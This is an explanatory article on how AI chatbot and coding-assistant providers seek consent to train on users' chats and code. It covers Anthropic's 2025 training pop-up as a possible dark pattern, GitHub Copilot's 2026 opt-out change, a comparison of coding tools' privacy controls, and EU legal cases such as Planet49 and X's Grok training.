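Users elsewhere may get a choice first. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt in which OpenAI asks people to opt in before it personalises their adverts. The article does not name a country. OpenAI says personalised adverts are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so the prompt may be for regions with stricter privacy law, or OpenAI may have changed its approach since the American test began. Either way, OpenAI did not ask first in the American test, although it evidently can.

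OpenAI keeps adverts away from chats about sensitive topics, including personal health, and does not show them in temporary chats or to users it identifies as under 18. The health rule covers where adverts appear, but OpenAI does not say on the same page whether a health detail in a user's memory can influence an advert beside a later chat about dinner. That case is close to the one that worried King.

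Users on ChatGPT's Free plan can turn off adverts without paying, but they get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. This is bundling, but OpenAI explains the trade-off when the user makes the choice, and adverts help to fund an expensive service. The steps are less balanced. To turn adverts off, a user has to open Settings, then Ads controls, choose to change plan, choose to reduce message limits, and confirm. Turning them back on takes one click on "Show ads", in a banner that ChatGPT may display when the user has just run out of messages.

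Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show adverts and will tell users clearly if that changes. Christakis found that the other chatbots in his comparison were also presented as ad-free in February 2026, but he questions whether they will stay ad-free as pressure to earn money from free users grows.

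## Was Claude's 2025 training pop-up a dark pattern?

The 2025 pop-up that asked Claude users about training was a mild dark pattern. It pushed people towards letting Anthropic train on their chats, but it gave them a better chance to refuse than a silent default would have. The case is unusually well documented because Anthropic changed the rules for existing users and asked for their choice on a screen that journalists could copy.

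### What Anthropic changed

Before the change, Anthropic did not train on ordinary consumer chats. The UK version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (1 May 2025) ruled out training on non-public material, except conversations that a user had rated or safety filters had flagged.

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, that it would train on chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans. The change also covered coding sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, on those plans, but it did not apply to commercial plans. Anthropic would use only chats that people started or resumed under the new terms, and it promised to leave deleted chats out of future training. Users could choose whether to allow training, and Anthropic would keep their data for five years if they did and 30 days if they didn't.

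New users would make the choice at sign-up, and existing users would make it in a pop-up. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) gave the original deadline for existing users as 28 September. Anthropic then moved it to 8 October. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists the change as minor and does not explain it. After that date, people had to answer before they could keep using Claude.

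Anthropic gave two reasons for wanting users' conversations. They would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats, and they would help later models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning. *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training*, a summary by meetpateltech, quotes Anthropic's claim in its FAQ that developers who debug code with a model provide "valuable signals" for similar tasks. The coding example is convincing because a debugging session often ends with a program that runs or doesn't, so the text records which suggestion worked.

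The safety reason is weaker, since Anthropic could already train its safety systems on flagged chats. But it lacked harmful chats that the filters had missed and a broad sample of harmless ones.

### What people saw

Below the heading "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", the pop-up had a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude", which was already on. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*, the switch was small and easy to miss, the "Accept" button was large and black, and a "Not now" option was faint. Users pressed "Accept" whether they agreed to training or refused it, but those who refused had to turn off the switch first.

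Hacker News users argued over whether the pop-up made training opt-in or opt-out, and Anthropic's documents support both readings. The announcement describes a "choice to allow" training, while the new *Consumer Terms of Service* for the European Economic Area and Switzerland permit training "unless you opt out".

By Anthropic's account, people who never answered the pop-up contributed nothing to training, because the new rules did not apply until they accepted and they could not continue using Claude after the deadline without answering. The Decoder was therefore wrong that anyone who failed to opt out by the deadline would be allowing training. The people at risk were those who pressed the big button to clear the window without reading it, since doing so contributed all their later chats.

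### The case against the pop-up and the case for it

The Decoder called the interface manipulative, citing the size of the button, the preselected switch and its positive wording. It also argued that the design broke European rules on consent, which is a separate question from whether it steered people.

Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to the terms of online services, objected to the new default. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler (2025) described a move from opt-in, where Anthropic trained on chats only if a user enabled a setting, to opt-out. No such setting appears in the May 2025 terms. If those terms fully describe the earlier policy, the change was bigger than Wheeler suggested, because Anthropic went from promising not to train on ordinary chats to training on them unless the user objected.

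That promise had mattered to some customers. One Hacker News commenter wrote that "the whole appeal" of paying Anthropic was the impression that it did nothing with users' data. Another had paid £180 for a year's subscription about three weeks before the new terms appeared.

*Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, called Anthropic's update to its terms a "quiet change". That is a poor description, because Anthropic announced the change publicly, emailed users about it and showed it to everyone who opened the app.

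The best argument for the design is that Anthropic asked users first. It could have changed the terms, sent an email and started training on the chats of everyone who did nothing. A Hacker News user who would have preferred a different default still thanked the company for making existing users choose. The switch was also on the same screen as the button, so users didn't have to search the settings, and BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* called refusing "very easy". Users who refused kept all their features. People who wanted more time could press "Not now" and had up to 41 days from the announcement to decide.

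Users could also change their minds later. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning the switch off keeps both new and stored chats out of future training runs, but does not affect finished models or training that has already started. OpenAI's promise covers only new conversations.

One commenter predicted that Anthropic would soon drop the opt-out because hardly anyone would use it. Anthropic had not done so by July 2026, when it listed users' control over training among its commitments.

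Neither side's points settle whether the pop-up was a dark pattern, because a screen can ask every user and still lead many of them to an answer they don't want. It helps to ask whether the two answers were equally easy to give, whether users learned what they were deciding, and whether a neutral prompt would have produced different answers.

### Were the two answers equally easy to give?

Agreeing took one click and refusing took two. That gap is small compared with the invented Pellow's, where agreeing took one click and refusing took six, and a reviewer who only counted clicks might accept it. But Anthropic could have eliminated the gap with two buttons of the same size, one for each answer.

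The difference in prominence matters more than the extra click. Someone who opened Claude to get work done saw a large button that let them continue, and nothing about it suggested doing something else first. "Not now" didn't help anyone who wanted to refuse, because it only postponed the question.

The button's label also made refusing confusing. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that people had to press "Accept" whether the switch was on or off, which left it unclear whether they were accepting the terms or the training. Another reported that switches elsewhere in Claude turned blue when on and black when off, while this one was grey in both positions. In experiments with cookie buttons, using colour to make one option stand out has had small effects, but the switch's colour was supposed to show users what they had chosen. One person guessed that the switch was grey because of foreign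 laws on button design.

Claude Code apparently presented the same choice better. A Hacker News user described it there as "just a straight question in the terminal", the text window where programmers type commands. If that is right, Anthropic was using a plainer version at the same time.

The pop-up therefore fails this test, but narrowly.

### Did users learn what they were deciding?

The text about training was reasonably clear. According to a Hacker News user who quoted the line that went with the switch, Anthropic asked people to allow "the use of your chats and coding sessions" to train and improve its models. This is more informative than "Improve the model for everyone" because it specifies both the data and what the company will do with it.

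The pop-up's heading, "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", suggested a routine legal notice, which most people have learned to dismiss. One Hacker News user mentioned having dismissed a similar prompt in a messaging app for years without any trouble. Users had to accept the new terms to keep using Claude, but they were free to refuse training. By putting both behind one button, Anthropic made the optional part look like a detail of the compulsory one. A heading such as "May we train on your chats?" would have made clear that training was a separate choice.

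People were particularly confused by the five-year retention period. One commenter complained that the pop-up didn't make clear that retention and training were linked, and that only training had a switch. Another concluded that users had to accept five-year retention or stop using the service. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* said Anthropic kept users' data for five years even if they opted out, which contradicts Anthropic's announcement. If a journalist writing instructions for the setting got this wrong, many users probably did too. The mistake could also have discouraged people from opting out, since they would seem to gain less by doing so.

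Other users did not know what they had answered. The customer with the annual subscription wrote that they "had to say yes to get any further", and found out later that their switch was off. Another, who makes a point of reading update windows, could not remember being asked and suspected that the window had closed while they were typing. These accounts don't show how common the confusion was, only that the pop-up confused some people who cared about their choice.

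Even after a refusal, rated and flagged conversations could still be used for training. The old terms had much the same exceptions, so users lost nothing on this point, but a person turning off the switch could easily have thought they were refusing all training.

On this test the switch's own text passes, while the heading and the explanation of retention fail.

### Would a neutral prompt have produced different answers?

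The most important of the three questions is whether people would have answered differently, because the definition of a dark pattern depends on it. It is also the hardest to answer, because Anthropic does not appear to have published how many users left the switch on.

Suppose that a share $r$ of users would refuse if a neutral prompt asked them, with two equal buttons and nothing preselected. Suppose also that a share $m$ of those people pressed "Accept" on the real pop-up without touching the switch. If nobody turned the switch off by mistake, the share of users with training on is

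$$1 - r + rm$$

and the share of those users who are there against their wishes is

$$\frac{rm}{1 - r + rm}$$

The design did little harm if nearly everyone who minded training noticed the switch, however many people left it on. Some invented numbers illustrate this. If 40% of users would refuse training when asked neutrally, and half of them missed the switch, 80% end up with training on instead of 60%, and a quarter of that 80% would rather Anthropic didn't use their chats. If only one in ten of the unwilling missed the switch, 64% have training on, and about 6% of those are unwilling.

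The experiments on defaults suggest that $m$ was well above zero, though probably lower than on a cookie notice, since Claude's users had more at stake. A preselected switch and a large "Accept" button very likely led to different answers than two equal buttons would have.

Anthropic could easily have measured the effect of the pop-up's design by showing a random tenth of its users a neutral version. Its records may already allow a rough comparison between people who first answered the question in the pop-up and those who first answered it in Claude Code. That comparison would be biased, because programmers know more about training than most users and have employers' code to protect. But those differences would be unlikely to explain a large gap among programmers alone.

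A neutral prompt would very likely have led more users to refuse, so the pop-up meets the definition of a dark pattern. It was a mild one because users could refuse with one click on the first screen, and that option was described in fairly plain words.

### Is default-on training a dark pattern in itself?

Most chatbots never showed users a pop-up like Claude's. They train on users' chats by default and provide a switch to turn this off, so the broader question is whether that arrangement is a dark pattern even when the switch works.

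A setting is not a dark pattern merely because it is on by default and involves personal data. Email services scan incoming messages for spam by default, and nearly everyone would choose that if asked. A bad default is one that many people would refuse if asked plainly, and that many of those people don't manage to refuse. The EDPB's "deceptive snugness" is stricter because it doesn't depend on what people would have chosen.

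Training on chats meets the second condition, because most users in the British surveys did not know that they could opt out, and a switch is no use to somebody who has never heard of it. Whether many people would refuse is less certain, and depends a good deal on how the question describes training.

Companies argue that training on chats gives everyone a better model, including people who never think about the setting. Chats probably do help, but developers have published few measurements of how much. For years, Anthropic sold Claude against ChatGPT and Gemini, which had training on by default while Claude did not. This is some evidence that a company can manage without the chats.

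The relevant figure is also smaller than the value of all the chats, because a company that asked plainly would still get many of them. In the invented example above, preselection raised the share of users from 60% to 80%, which is a third more text. More text of the same kind usually helps a model less and less, so the improvement would be well under a third. The argument is stronger when the alternative is an unmentioned switch that is off by default, since hardly anyone would find it and turn it on.

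People who volunteer their chats may differ from everyone else. WildChat, a public collection of conversations, came from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to a chatbot. Anthropic notes that public collections like this "only capture specific contexts and use cases".

Suppose that 10% of all chats are about health. Under opt-in, if people share 5% of their health chats and 20% of their other chats, health chats make up 2.7% of the training data. Under opt-out, if they leave training on for 80% of health chats and 95% of other chats, health chats make up 8.6%. A model trained on the opt-in data might well be worse at answering health questions.

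The company can correct much of this by counting each volunteered health chat four times, which brings the share back to 10%. To do that it needs to know the true mix of topics, which it can learn without training on anybody's chats. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations by topic and summarizes them, leaving out topics that too few people raised. The correction fails if volunteers' health chats differ from other people's, for example because people keep their most serious illnesses to themselves.

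That failure exposes a problem with the whole argument. Most chats missing from a volunteer collection are missing because their owners did not want to share them. Default-on training reduces this bias partly by collecting chats from people who would have said no, so a company cannot treat the less biased data as a separate benefit to weigh against their objections.

**Respect for what people want.** Any default leaves some people with a setting they would not have picked. With training on, the people who lose are those who mind and don't switch it off. With training off, they are those who would gladly contribute and don't switch it on. If inertia holds the same share of both groups, default-on does less harm overall only when

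$$\frac{C}{B} < \frac{1 - r}{r}$$

where $C$ is the harm of having one's chats used unwillingly, $B$ is the loss from leaving out a willing person's chats, and $r$ is again the share who would refuse. If 40% would refuse, default-on is better only if $C$ is less than one and a half times $B$. If 10% would refuse, it is better as long as $C$ is less than nine times $B$.

For the individual, $C$ is surely much larger than $B$. Someone wrongly left out can join at any time and has lost almost nothing, whereas someone wrongly included cannot get their chats out of a finished model. A company can fairly reply that $B$ should include the small loss to everyone who would have used a better model, which adds up across hundreds of millions of users. But the company making this calculation also profits from the data and has not published an estimate of $B$ or $C$.

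Anthropic's existing users also had a claim based on the terms they had joined under, which ruled out training on ordinary chats. The best guess is that they wanted to keep those terms, so their switch should have been off by default even if new users' switches were on. Anthropic already gives its commercial customers this protection. According to its *Data policies* for Claude Code, it trains its generative models on their code and prompts only if they have chosen to provide them for that purpose.

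A Hacker News commenter expected ordinary users, already tired of cookie pop-ups, to pay little attention to Claude's training switch. If every service asked about each use of data, people would answer carelessly, and their answers would mean no more than a default.

This is a reasonable defence of a silent default for minor matters, but whether to train on someone's conversations is a bigger decision, and users need to make it only once per account. The argument also doesn't justify the design of Claude's pop-up, because Anthropic was already interrupting every user and a neutral question would not have interrupted anyone more often. Once a company has decided to ask, starting the switch on saves a click for people who agree, but mostly benefits the company.

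Default-on training, as most chatbots run it in late 2026, is probably a dark pattern in effect, and a worse one than Claude's pop-up, because providers never ask most of the people it affects. A provider could defend it by plainly asking a random sample of users and showing that nearly all of them agreed, as they would for spam filters.

Critics have a practical reason to distinguish Anthropic's pop-up from OpenAI's silent default. If companies are criticised more for asking badly than for not asking, the safest course for the next one is to leave out the pop-up. The Decoder put Anthropic's pop-up in its headline and mentioned OpenAI's default only in passing, partly because the pop-up was new and could be shown in a screenshot.

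## How do AI coding products ask for the use of code?

Most AI coding products treat code the way chatbots treat chats. The company trains on code from individual accounts unless the user turns off a setting, and does not train on code from organisations' accounts. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share their projects, adopted this arrangement for its assistant Copilot in April 2026. Refusing is harder than with a chatbot, because a programmer may need to change several settings in different places, and the code often belongs to somebody else.

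### What a coding assistant sends

A coding assistant needs the surrounding code to suggest the next line of a program, so it sends that code to its provider. GitHub says that Copilot may collect prompts, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the structure of the repository (the folder that holds a project's files and their history), how the programmer moves around in it, ratings, and suggestions that the programmer accepted or changed, all for training. The changed suggestions are probably the most valuable, because the programmer has in effect corrected the model's work.

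Agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, need to read more than the lines near the cursor. When a user runs Claude Code in a browser, Anthropic copies the repository to one of its own machines, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, can index a whole project. It uploads the code in small chunks and turns them into embeddings, lists of numbers used to search code by meaning, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. It discards the text after each request but may store the embeddings and file names.

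Users of AI coding products may not own any of the code they work on. An employee's code usually belongs to the employer, a freelancer's often belongs to the client, and an open-source project may have hundreds of authors. Under GitHub's 2026 terms, users who do not opt out grant GitHub and its affiliates a licence to train on their inputs and outputs. An employee may have no right to grant that licence, and the employer never sees the setting.

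### GitHub Copilot's change of April 2026

On 25 March 2026 GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train its models on data from users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The change did not apply to the Business and Enterprise plans, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Students and teachers who get the Pro plan free were also exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

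GitHub had changed its policy before. Copilot originally trained on user data and later stopped, according to Roboin Blog's *GitHub to use Copilot data for AI training from April 24* (2026). In Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), a developer who uses Copilot at work recalls GitHub clearly stating that it would not train on data from any plan. People who chose Copilot while that policy was in place have much the same complaint as Claude's existing users had in 2025.

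GitHub told Copilot users about the change thirty days ahead, by email and in two posts on its website. Neither post mentions a prompt that users had to answer, and a user who missed the email began contributing data on 24 April without doing anything. Anthropic's pop-up, which also covered Claude Code, at least made people press a button before any training on their data began.

The control is under "Privacy" in the account settings on GitHub's website. Programmers mostly use Copilot inside a code editor, so they are unlikely to come across the control while they work.

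GitHub carried over earlier refusals, so anyone who had already stopped it from collecting Copilot data for "product improvements" stayed out of training. That is sensible, since somebody who objects to product improvement is unlikely to welcome training. But GitHub also treated silence as consent to training. Users who left the old setting on while GitHub was ruling out training had accepted product improvement at most, yet their data is now used for training unless they opt out. heise online reported that people who had objected to "public code matching" were also exempt, but GitHub mentions only the product-improvement setting, so those users may want to check their training setting.

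In some respects, a refusal on Copilot covers more than one on ChatGPT. When a user refuses, GitHub also leaves their ratings out of training, and it announced no exception for feedback. The refusal also applies to Microsoft and GitHub's other affiliates. GitHub promises not to share the data with outside AI model providers or "other independent service providers", but ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* points to an FAQ in which GitHub reserves the right to hire service providers to help with training.

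GitHub's promise about private repositories, which only invited people can see, is easy to misread. GitHub does not train on private code "at rest", meaning code in storage. But when somebody uses Copilot in a private repository, the code that Copilot processes counts as interaction data, and GitHub may train on it. GitHub explains this openly, but a programmer who uses Copilot on a project every day for a year has probably sent it most of the files they changed, so the promise protects less than it seems to.

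GitHub's main argument was that real-world data makes better models. Its first models were trained on public data and hand-written code samples. In the year before the announcement, it added data from Microsoft employees, and programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. That is more evidence than most companies have offered for training on users' data, but the announcement gives no figures, and people sometimes accept suggestions that turn out to be wrong.

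The Microsoft result also doesn't show that GitHub needed an opt-out, because the gain came from Microsoft's own staff, whose code the company presumably owns. GitHub could fairly reply that Microsoft employees don't write the same code as students or hobbyists, and it did mention wanting a more diverse range of uses. An estimate of how much the models gain from people who never answered, beyond the gain from employees and volunteers, would help.

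GitHub also defended the change by saying it was in line with "established industry practices". This was true by March 2026, partly because Anthropic had made a similar change seven months earlier. But if every company can justify the practice by pointing to the others, how common it is says little about whether users want it.

In its announcement, GitHub describes participation as something users choose, although it is the default and most participants will not have made a decision. GitHub introduces its list of data with "Should you decide to participate in this program" and thanks people who "choose to help us improve our models".

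### Six products compared

The table compares Copilot with four rivals and goose, an open-source agent that works with models from many companies. The entries come from the providers' own documents, except Claude Code's default, which comes from the consumer sign-up described earlier.

| Product and date | Training on individual accounts | Where to refuse | Organisations' accounts | Telemetry and bug reports |
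|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, spring 2026 | On | GitHub's website, account settings, Privacy | No training on Business or Enterprise | Not established |
| Cursor, now Grok Build, November 2026 | Possible while Privacy Mode is off; default not stated | In the editor: Cursor Settings, General, Privacy Mode | Privacy Mode on by default for teams; administrators can lock it | Not established |
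| Claude Code, 2026 | On unless the user changes the preselected choice | Claude's website, privacy settings | No training unless the organisation opts in | Separate switches for telemetry, error reports, feedback and surveys |
| Codex, autumn 2026 | On for tasks; default for full environments not stated | ChatGPT's data controls or the privacy portal for tasks; Codex settings for environments | No training unless the organisation opts in | Not established |
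| Google Antigravity, 2026 | On | Settings, Account, "Enable Telemetry" | Separate terms | Same switch as training |
| goose, 2026 | Depends on the model provider | The model provider's settings | Depends on the model provider | One switch for anonymous usage data |

To refuse training on their code, Cursor users turn Privacy Mode on, while Copilot users turn a setting off. Someone who uses both and remembers only leaving the setting off will be wrong about whether one of them can train on their code.

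With goose, the provider of the chosen model decides what happens to the code. goose's *Anonymous Usage Data* warns that prompts may be sent to that provider, whose own policies then apply. The only switch in goose's privacy settings therefore does not control whether code is used for training, though a user could easily assume that it does.

Codex has separate training settings for users' tasks and for their "full environments". Users can refuse training on their tasks through ChatGPT's data controls, but OpenAI warns that neither those controls nor its privacy portal affects the environments setting. A user who allows training on environments may share much more code than they typed into prompts, so separate settings are defensible, but they would be easier to manage on one page.

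Claude Code offers the largest number of separate switches. Anthropic provides one each for telemetry, error reports, the command that sends feedback and the surveys that pop up during a session. These switches are environment variables, short text settings that programmers routinely use, and a single variable turns off all four. An account setting on Claude's website controls training separately, so a programmer who has disabled all four may still have training on.

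Claude Code's feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. Answering the survey in Claude Code records only a rating. Anthropic may then ask separately to see the transcript, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Don't ask again". It uploads the transcript only if the user chooses "Yes", keeps it for up to six months and does not train on it. OpenAI, by contrast, treats a rating in ChatGPT as permission to train on the whole conversation.

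Claude Code's main choice is cruder because it ties training to five years of storage, as *The Coding Agent Data Deal* (2026) points out. A programmer who is willing to help improve the model but doesn't want a client's code stored until 2031 has to refuse both.

### Cursor under a new owner

SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). At the end of November it renamed the editor Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

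Cursor's Privacy Mode has the best location of any of these controls, inside the editor and two steps from the settings shortcut. Cursor's *Privacy and data* promises that when the mode is on, neither Cursor nor its model providers will train on the user's code. The default for individuals is less clear. Cursor tells them how to switch the mode on and mentions a default only for teams, which suggests that it starts off for individuals. But Cursor's data-use overview refers to users who "choose to turn off" Privacy Mode, which suggests that it starts on.

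Privacy Mode also covers less than its name suggests. Cursor's help page includes the question of whether the setting prevents xAI, now part of SpaceX, from training on data from Grok Bot, an agent that works on a computer in the cloud. Cursor says that Grok Bot has "its own data flows" and refers users to other documents, without answering yes or no.

People have reason to ask where their data goes. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that engineers found a potential problem while Cursor was developing Grok Bot, in the weeks before its August launch. The investigation doesn't show that any data reached SpaceX, but an outsider can't rule that out from the settings.

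The takeover has also made an older promise less clear. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may pass prompts to the providers of the models a user selects, unless the account was created before 15 October 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, still recorded this rule in September 2026. SpaceX now both owns Cursor and provides one of its models, and the rule does not specify whether it would receive the code as owner or as model provider.

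In August Cursor launched Origin, a service for storing repositories, and turned it on by default for paid plans. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, found that Cursor had published no data terms for it. The default alone exposes little, because users still have to choose which GitHub repositories to connect. But they had to make that choice without terms explaining what Cursor would do with their code.

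### When "telemetry" includes the code

Telemetry usually means technical measurements, such as how fast a program runs and which features people use. Anthropic excludes code and file paths from Claude Code's telemetry. But in Antigravity, Google's coding agent, the "Enable Telemetry" switch also covers prompts and code.

Many of Google's users had little choice about moving to Antigravity. On 18 June 2026, Google closed its older coding tools, Gemini Code Assist and Gemini CLI, to people on individual plans. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs them to Antigravity.

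In Antigravity's terms, Google reserves the right to use people's "Interactions" to develop its machine learning, and to let employees and contractors read them. Anyone who objects should "navigate to settings". In *How can I completely opt out of the use of my data*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports having to accept this use when installing the program, with a promise that they could opt out later, and then finding no switch for training.

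In February 2026 another user, Allen2030 (2026), made the same complaint in *Urgent*. A reply written in the company's voice named "Enable Telemetry" as the "primary mechanism" and said that turning it off stops the collection of interactions. A different user objected that Google's documentation describes only what happens when the setting is on. The objection is fair, because collecting data when the setting is on does not strictly imply that collection stops when it is off.

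In a similar thread begun by j1251, *Data privacy for commercial use*, users asked Google to confirm explicitly that turning the switch off rules out storage, training and human review. After two months without an answer, one of them concluded that Google must be training on everything. The lack of a reply does not establish that, and the switch probably works. Google's terms promise a way to refuse, the telemetry switch is the only candidate, and Google cannot train on interactions it does not collect. But a forum reply is weak evidence to show a client, and one sentence in the documentation would be enough to fix that.

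The label leaves some people who refuse to share their code unsure whether they have refused. It leads others, who are happy to share crash reports, to leave the switch on and share their code too. Users can't send Google only the crash reports, because the same switch controls both. Gemini CLI had the same problem, since Google described its "Usage Statistics" setting as the single control for all optional data collection.

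### The account decides the terms

The same coding program can run under different terms depending on how the user signs in, even when the screen and the code are identical. If someone uses Claude Code with a personal Max subscription, consumer terms apply, and Anthropic trains on the session if the training setting is on. If they sign in with their company's API access, commercial terms apply, and Anthropic does not train on the session by default.

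Connecting a personal key to Cursor, a code that bills use to the user's own account with a model provider, can be less private than it seems. The requests still go through Cursor's servers, and Cursor's agreements that providers will store nothing no longer apply, so the provider's own policy applies instead. Users may think a personal key is the more private option because it seems to bypass Cursor.

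As with ChatGPT, paying more as an individual does not bring an exemption, so the companies may use data from both Copilot Pro+ and Claude Max subscribers. The exemption depends on whether an organisation holds the contract, and a freelancer may have no organisation. When j1251 asked how to use Antigravity for code they meant to sell, Google's two protected routes were largely unavailable. Antigravity did not yet support Workspace accounts, and the Google Cloud route was open only to invited teams.

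Companies have a decent reason to distinguish between plans, since an organisation can negotiate a contract and would not buy a tool that trained on its trade secrets. But the sensitivity of code doesn't depend on who pays for the assistant. A two-person firm on personal subscriptions may have as much to lose as a bank, relative to its size, and has to find each setting itself.

### One programmer's setting and everybody's code

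Washington State University responded to the Copilot change with its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, which requires people working on university code to use licences that the university manages. They may use a personal plan only if they turn training off and get written approval beforehand. The rule returns the decision to the owner of the code, but the university presumably can't see the settings of a personal account, so it relies on staff to turn training off.

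The risk of exposing code grows with the size of the team. Suppose that $n$ programmers work on one repository through personal accounts, and that each has a chance $s$ of leaving training on. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes some of the code is $1 - (1 - s)^n$. With ten programmers and $s$ at 10%, that is 65%. If each assistant sees a random 30% of the files, any given file has a 3% chance of exposure through each programmer, and a chance of $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%, of exposure through at least one of them. These inputs are invented, and the risk would be lower if colleagues reminded each other to opt out. But programmers who refuse can't prevent their own work from being exposed through a colleague's account.

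A commercial plan helps because an administrator can make the choice for everyone. Cursor lets administrators lock Privacy Mode so that team members can't turn it off. The lock doesn't apply if somebody opens the same project at home with a personal account.

GitHub does not train on interaction data from "enterprise-owned repositories", whichever plan the programmer is on, so this protection depends on who owns the code. This is the best approach among the six products to code with several owners, though the announcement does not explain how GitHub recognises such a repository when somebody works on a copy on their laptop. A small company or a volunteer project may not count as an enterprise.

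Exposing the code of a public open-source project does no harm because anyone can already read it, and a few lines from one private repository probably leave little trace in a large model. Stored copies are the bigger worry, as the leak of ChatGPT users' images showed, and filters remove only some of the sensitive material in them. GitHub says it uses filters to detect and remove sensitive data. When a Claude Code user agrees to share a transcript after a survey, Anthropic removes access keys and tokens that match known patterns but uploads the source code unchanged. Those patterns would not catch a company's pricing formula, which looks like any other code.

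## When does the law forbid such a design?

As of December 2026, neither EU nor US law plainly forbids companies from training on users' chats by default. But under EU law, a switch that is on by default doesn't count as consent, and regulators have good grounds to act against an opt-out that people can't find. In the United States, the clearest violation is misleading people about what a setting does.

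### Why a pre-ticked box fails only as consent

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs one of six legal grounds for each use of personal data. The two realistic grounds for training on chats are consent and legitimate interest. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a statement or a clear action. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Legitimate interest lets a company use the data without asking if it has a lawful aim, needs the data for that aim, and finds that people's interests don't outweigh the aim. People can object, but the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons.

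The leading case on preselection concerns a lottery that the online gaming company Planet49 ran in 2013. Its sign-up page had a pre-ticked box agreeing to advertising cookies, and a federation of German consumer organisations sued. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on 1 October 2019 that consent requires active behaviour. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2019), the court reasoned that it would be "impossible" to tell objectively whether someone who left the box ticked had agreed, because they might have ignored it. The court also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as agreeing to the cookies. *Planet49* (2019) also requires sites to tell users how long cookies last and whether third parties can read them.

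Planet49 had to rely on consent because a separate EU law requires it for optional cookies. No such rule clearly covers the text people type into a chatbot, so an AI company can rely on legitimate interest instead, as Google mainly does for Gemini chats. The company then doesn't need the switch to show that users agreed, so a switch that is on by default doesn't break the consent rules, but the company still has to pass the balancing test.

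The Decoder's claim that Claude's 2025 pop-up broke European consent rules therefore depends on which legal ground Anthropic used. If it was consent, the judgment is close to decisive, because pressing "Accept" when the training switch is already on is much like entering a lottery with a pre-ticked box. But Anthropic's European terms permit training "unless you opt out", which suggests it relied on legitimate interest.

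Health details are a harder problem for the companies. The GDPR generally forbids the use of data about health, religion, sexuality and a few other matters unless the person explicitly consents or a narrow exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions. A company that trains on millions of chats will take in some about illness. It can filter them, but removing names while leaving blood test results doesn't solve this problem.

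Critics can also cite a GDPR rule that, by default, a company may process only the data it needs for each purpose. A chatbot doesn't need to train on a question to answer it. But the company can reply that training is a separate purpose that does require the chats, which makes the rule less useful against default-on training.

### Why hiding the opt-out is riskier than the default

A company that relies on legitimate interest must still treat people fairly and make it easy for them to use their rights. The EDPB's guidelines on deceptive design mostly explain how particular designs breach these duties, and the names for several of Pellow's faults come from them. The guidelines are not binding law, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR.

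TikTok's case shows that regulators can act on button design without relying on the consent rules. In September 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million over its treatment of users aged 13 to 17. Part of the decision concerned two pop-ups that nudged these users towards making their accounts and videos public. In one, "Post Now" was in bold, dark text beside a paler "Cancel". The regulators found that this nudging breached the duty of fairness. They may be more lenient about a screen for adults.

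When a company relies on consent, the law is stricter about how refusing compares with accepting. In January 2022, France's regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because people could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. Under legitimate interest, there is no "accept" click to compare with, so a regulator has to judge whether objecting is easy in itself. That judgment is more open to dispute for a switch under a sensible heading, like ChatGPT's, than for one as well hidden as Pellow's.

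### X, Grok and the Irish regulator

In July 2024, users of the social network X noticed a setting, on by default, that let the company train its chatbot Grok on their posts and their conversations with it. X had been using Europeans' public posts for this since 7 May. Because X's European company is in Dublin, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises it on behalf of the EU.

Consumer organisations complained, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and in early August the DPC used an emergency power to ask Ireland's High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing. The Data Protection Commission (2024) said this was the first time it had taken such action as lead regulator for the EU. X called the case "unwarranted, overbroad" and said it had worked openly with regulators on Grok since late 2023, according to Irish Legal News' *DPC launches High Court proceedings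 over X’s AI tool*. X also told the court that it might be unable to offer its service in Europe if the regulator won, according to Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data*.

On 8 August X agreed to stop training Grok on the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, found the application urgent. She remarked that X seemed to have accepted that it needed extra protections for users, but had introduced them only months after the processing began, and not for all users at once. Meanwhile, she noted, X was training Grok on the data it had collected.

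X made its promise permanent on 4 September and the court struck out the case, so the judge never ruled on whether the default-on setting was lawful. X paid no fine in those proceedings.

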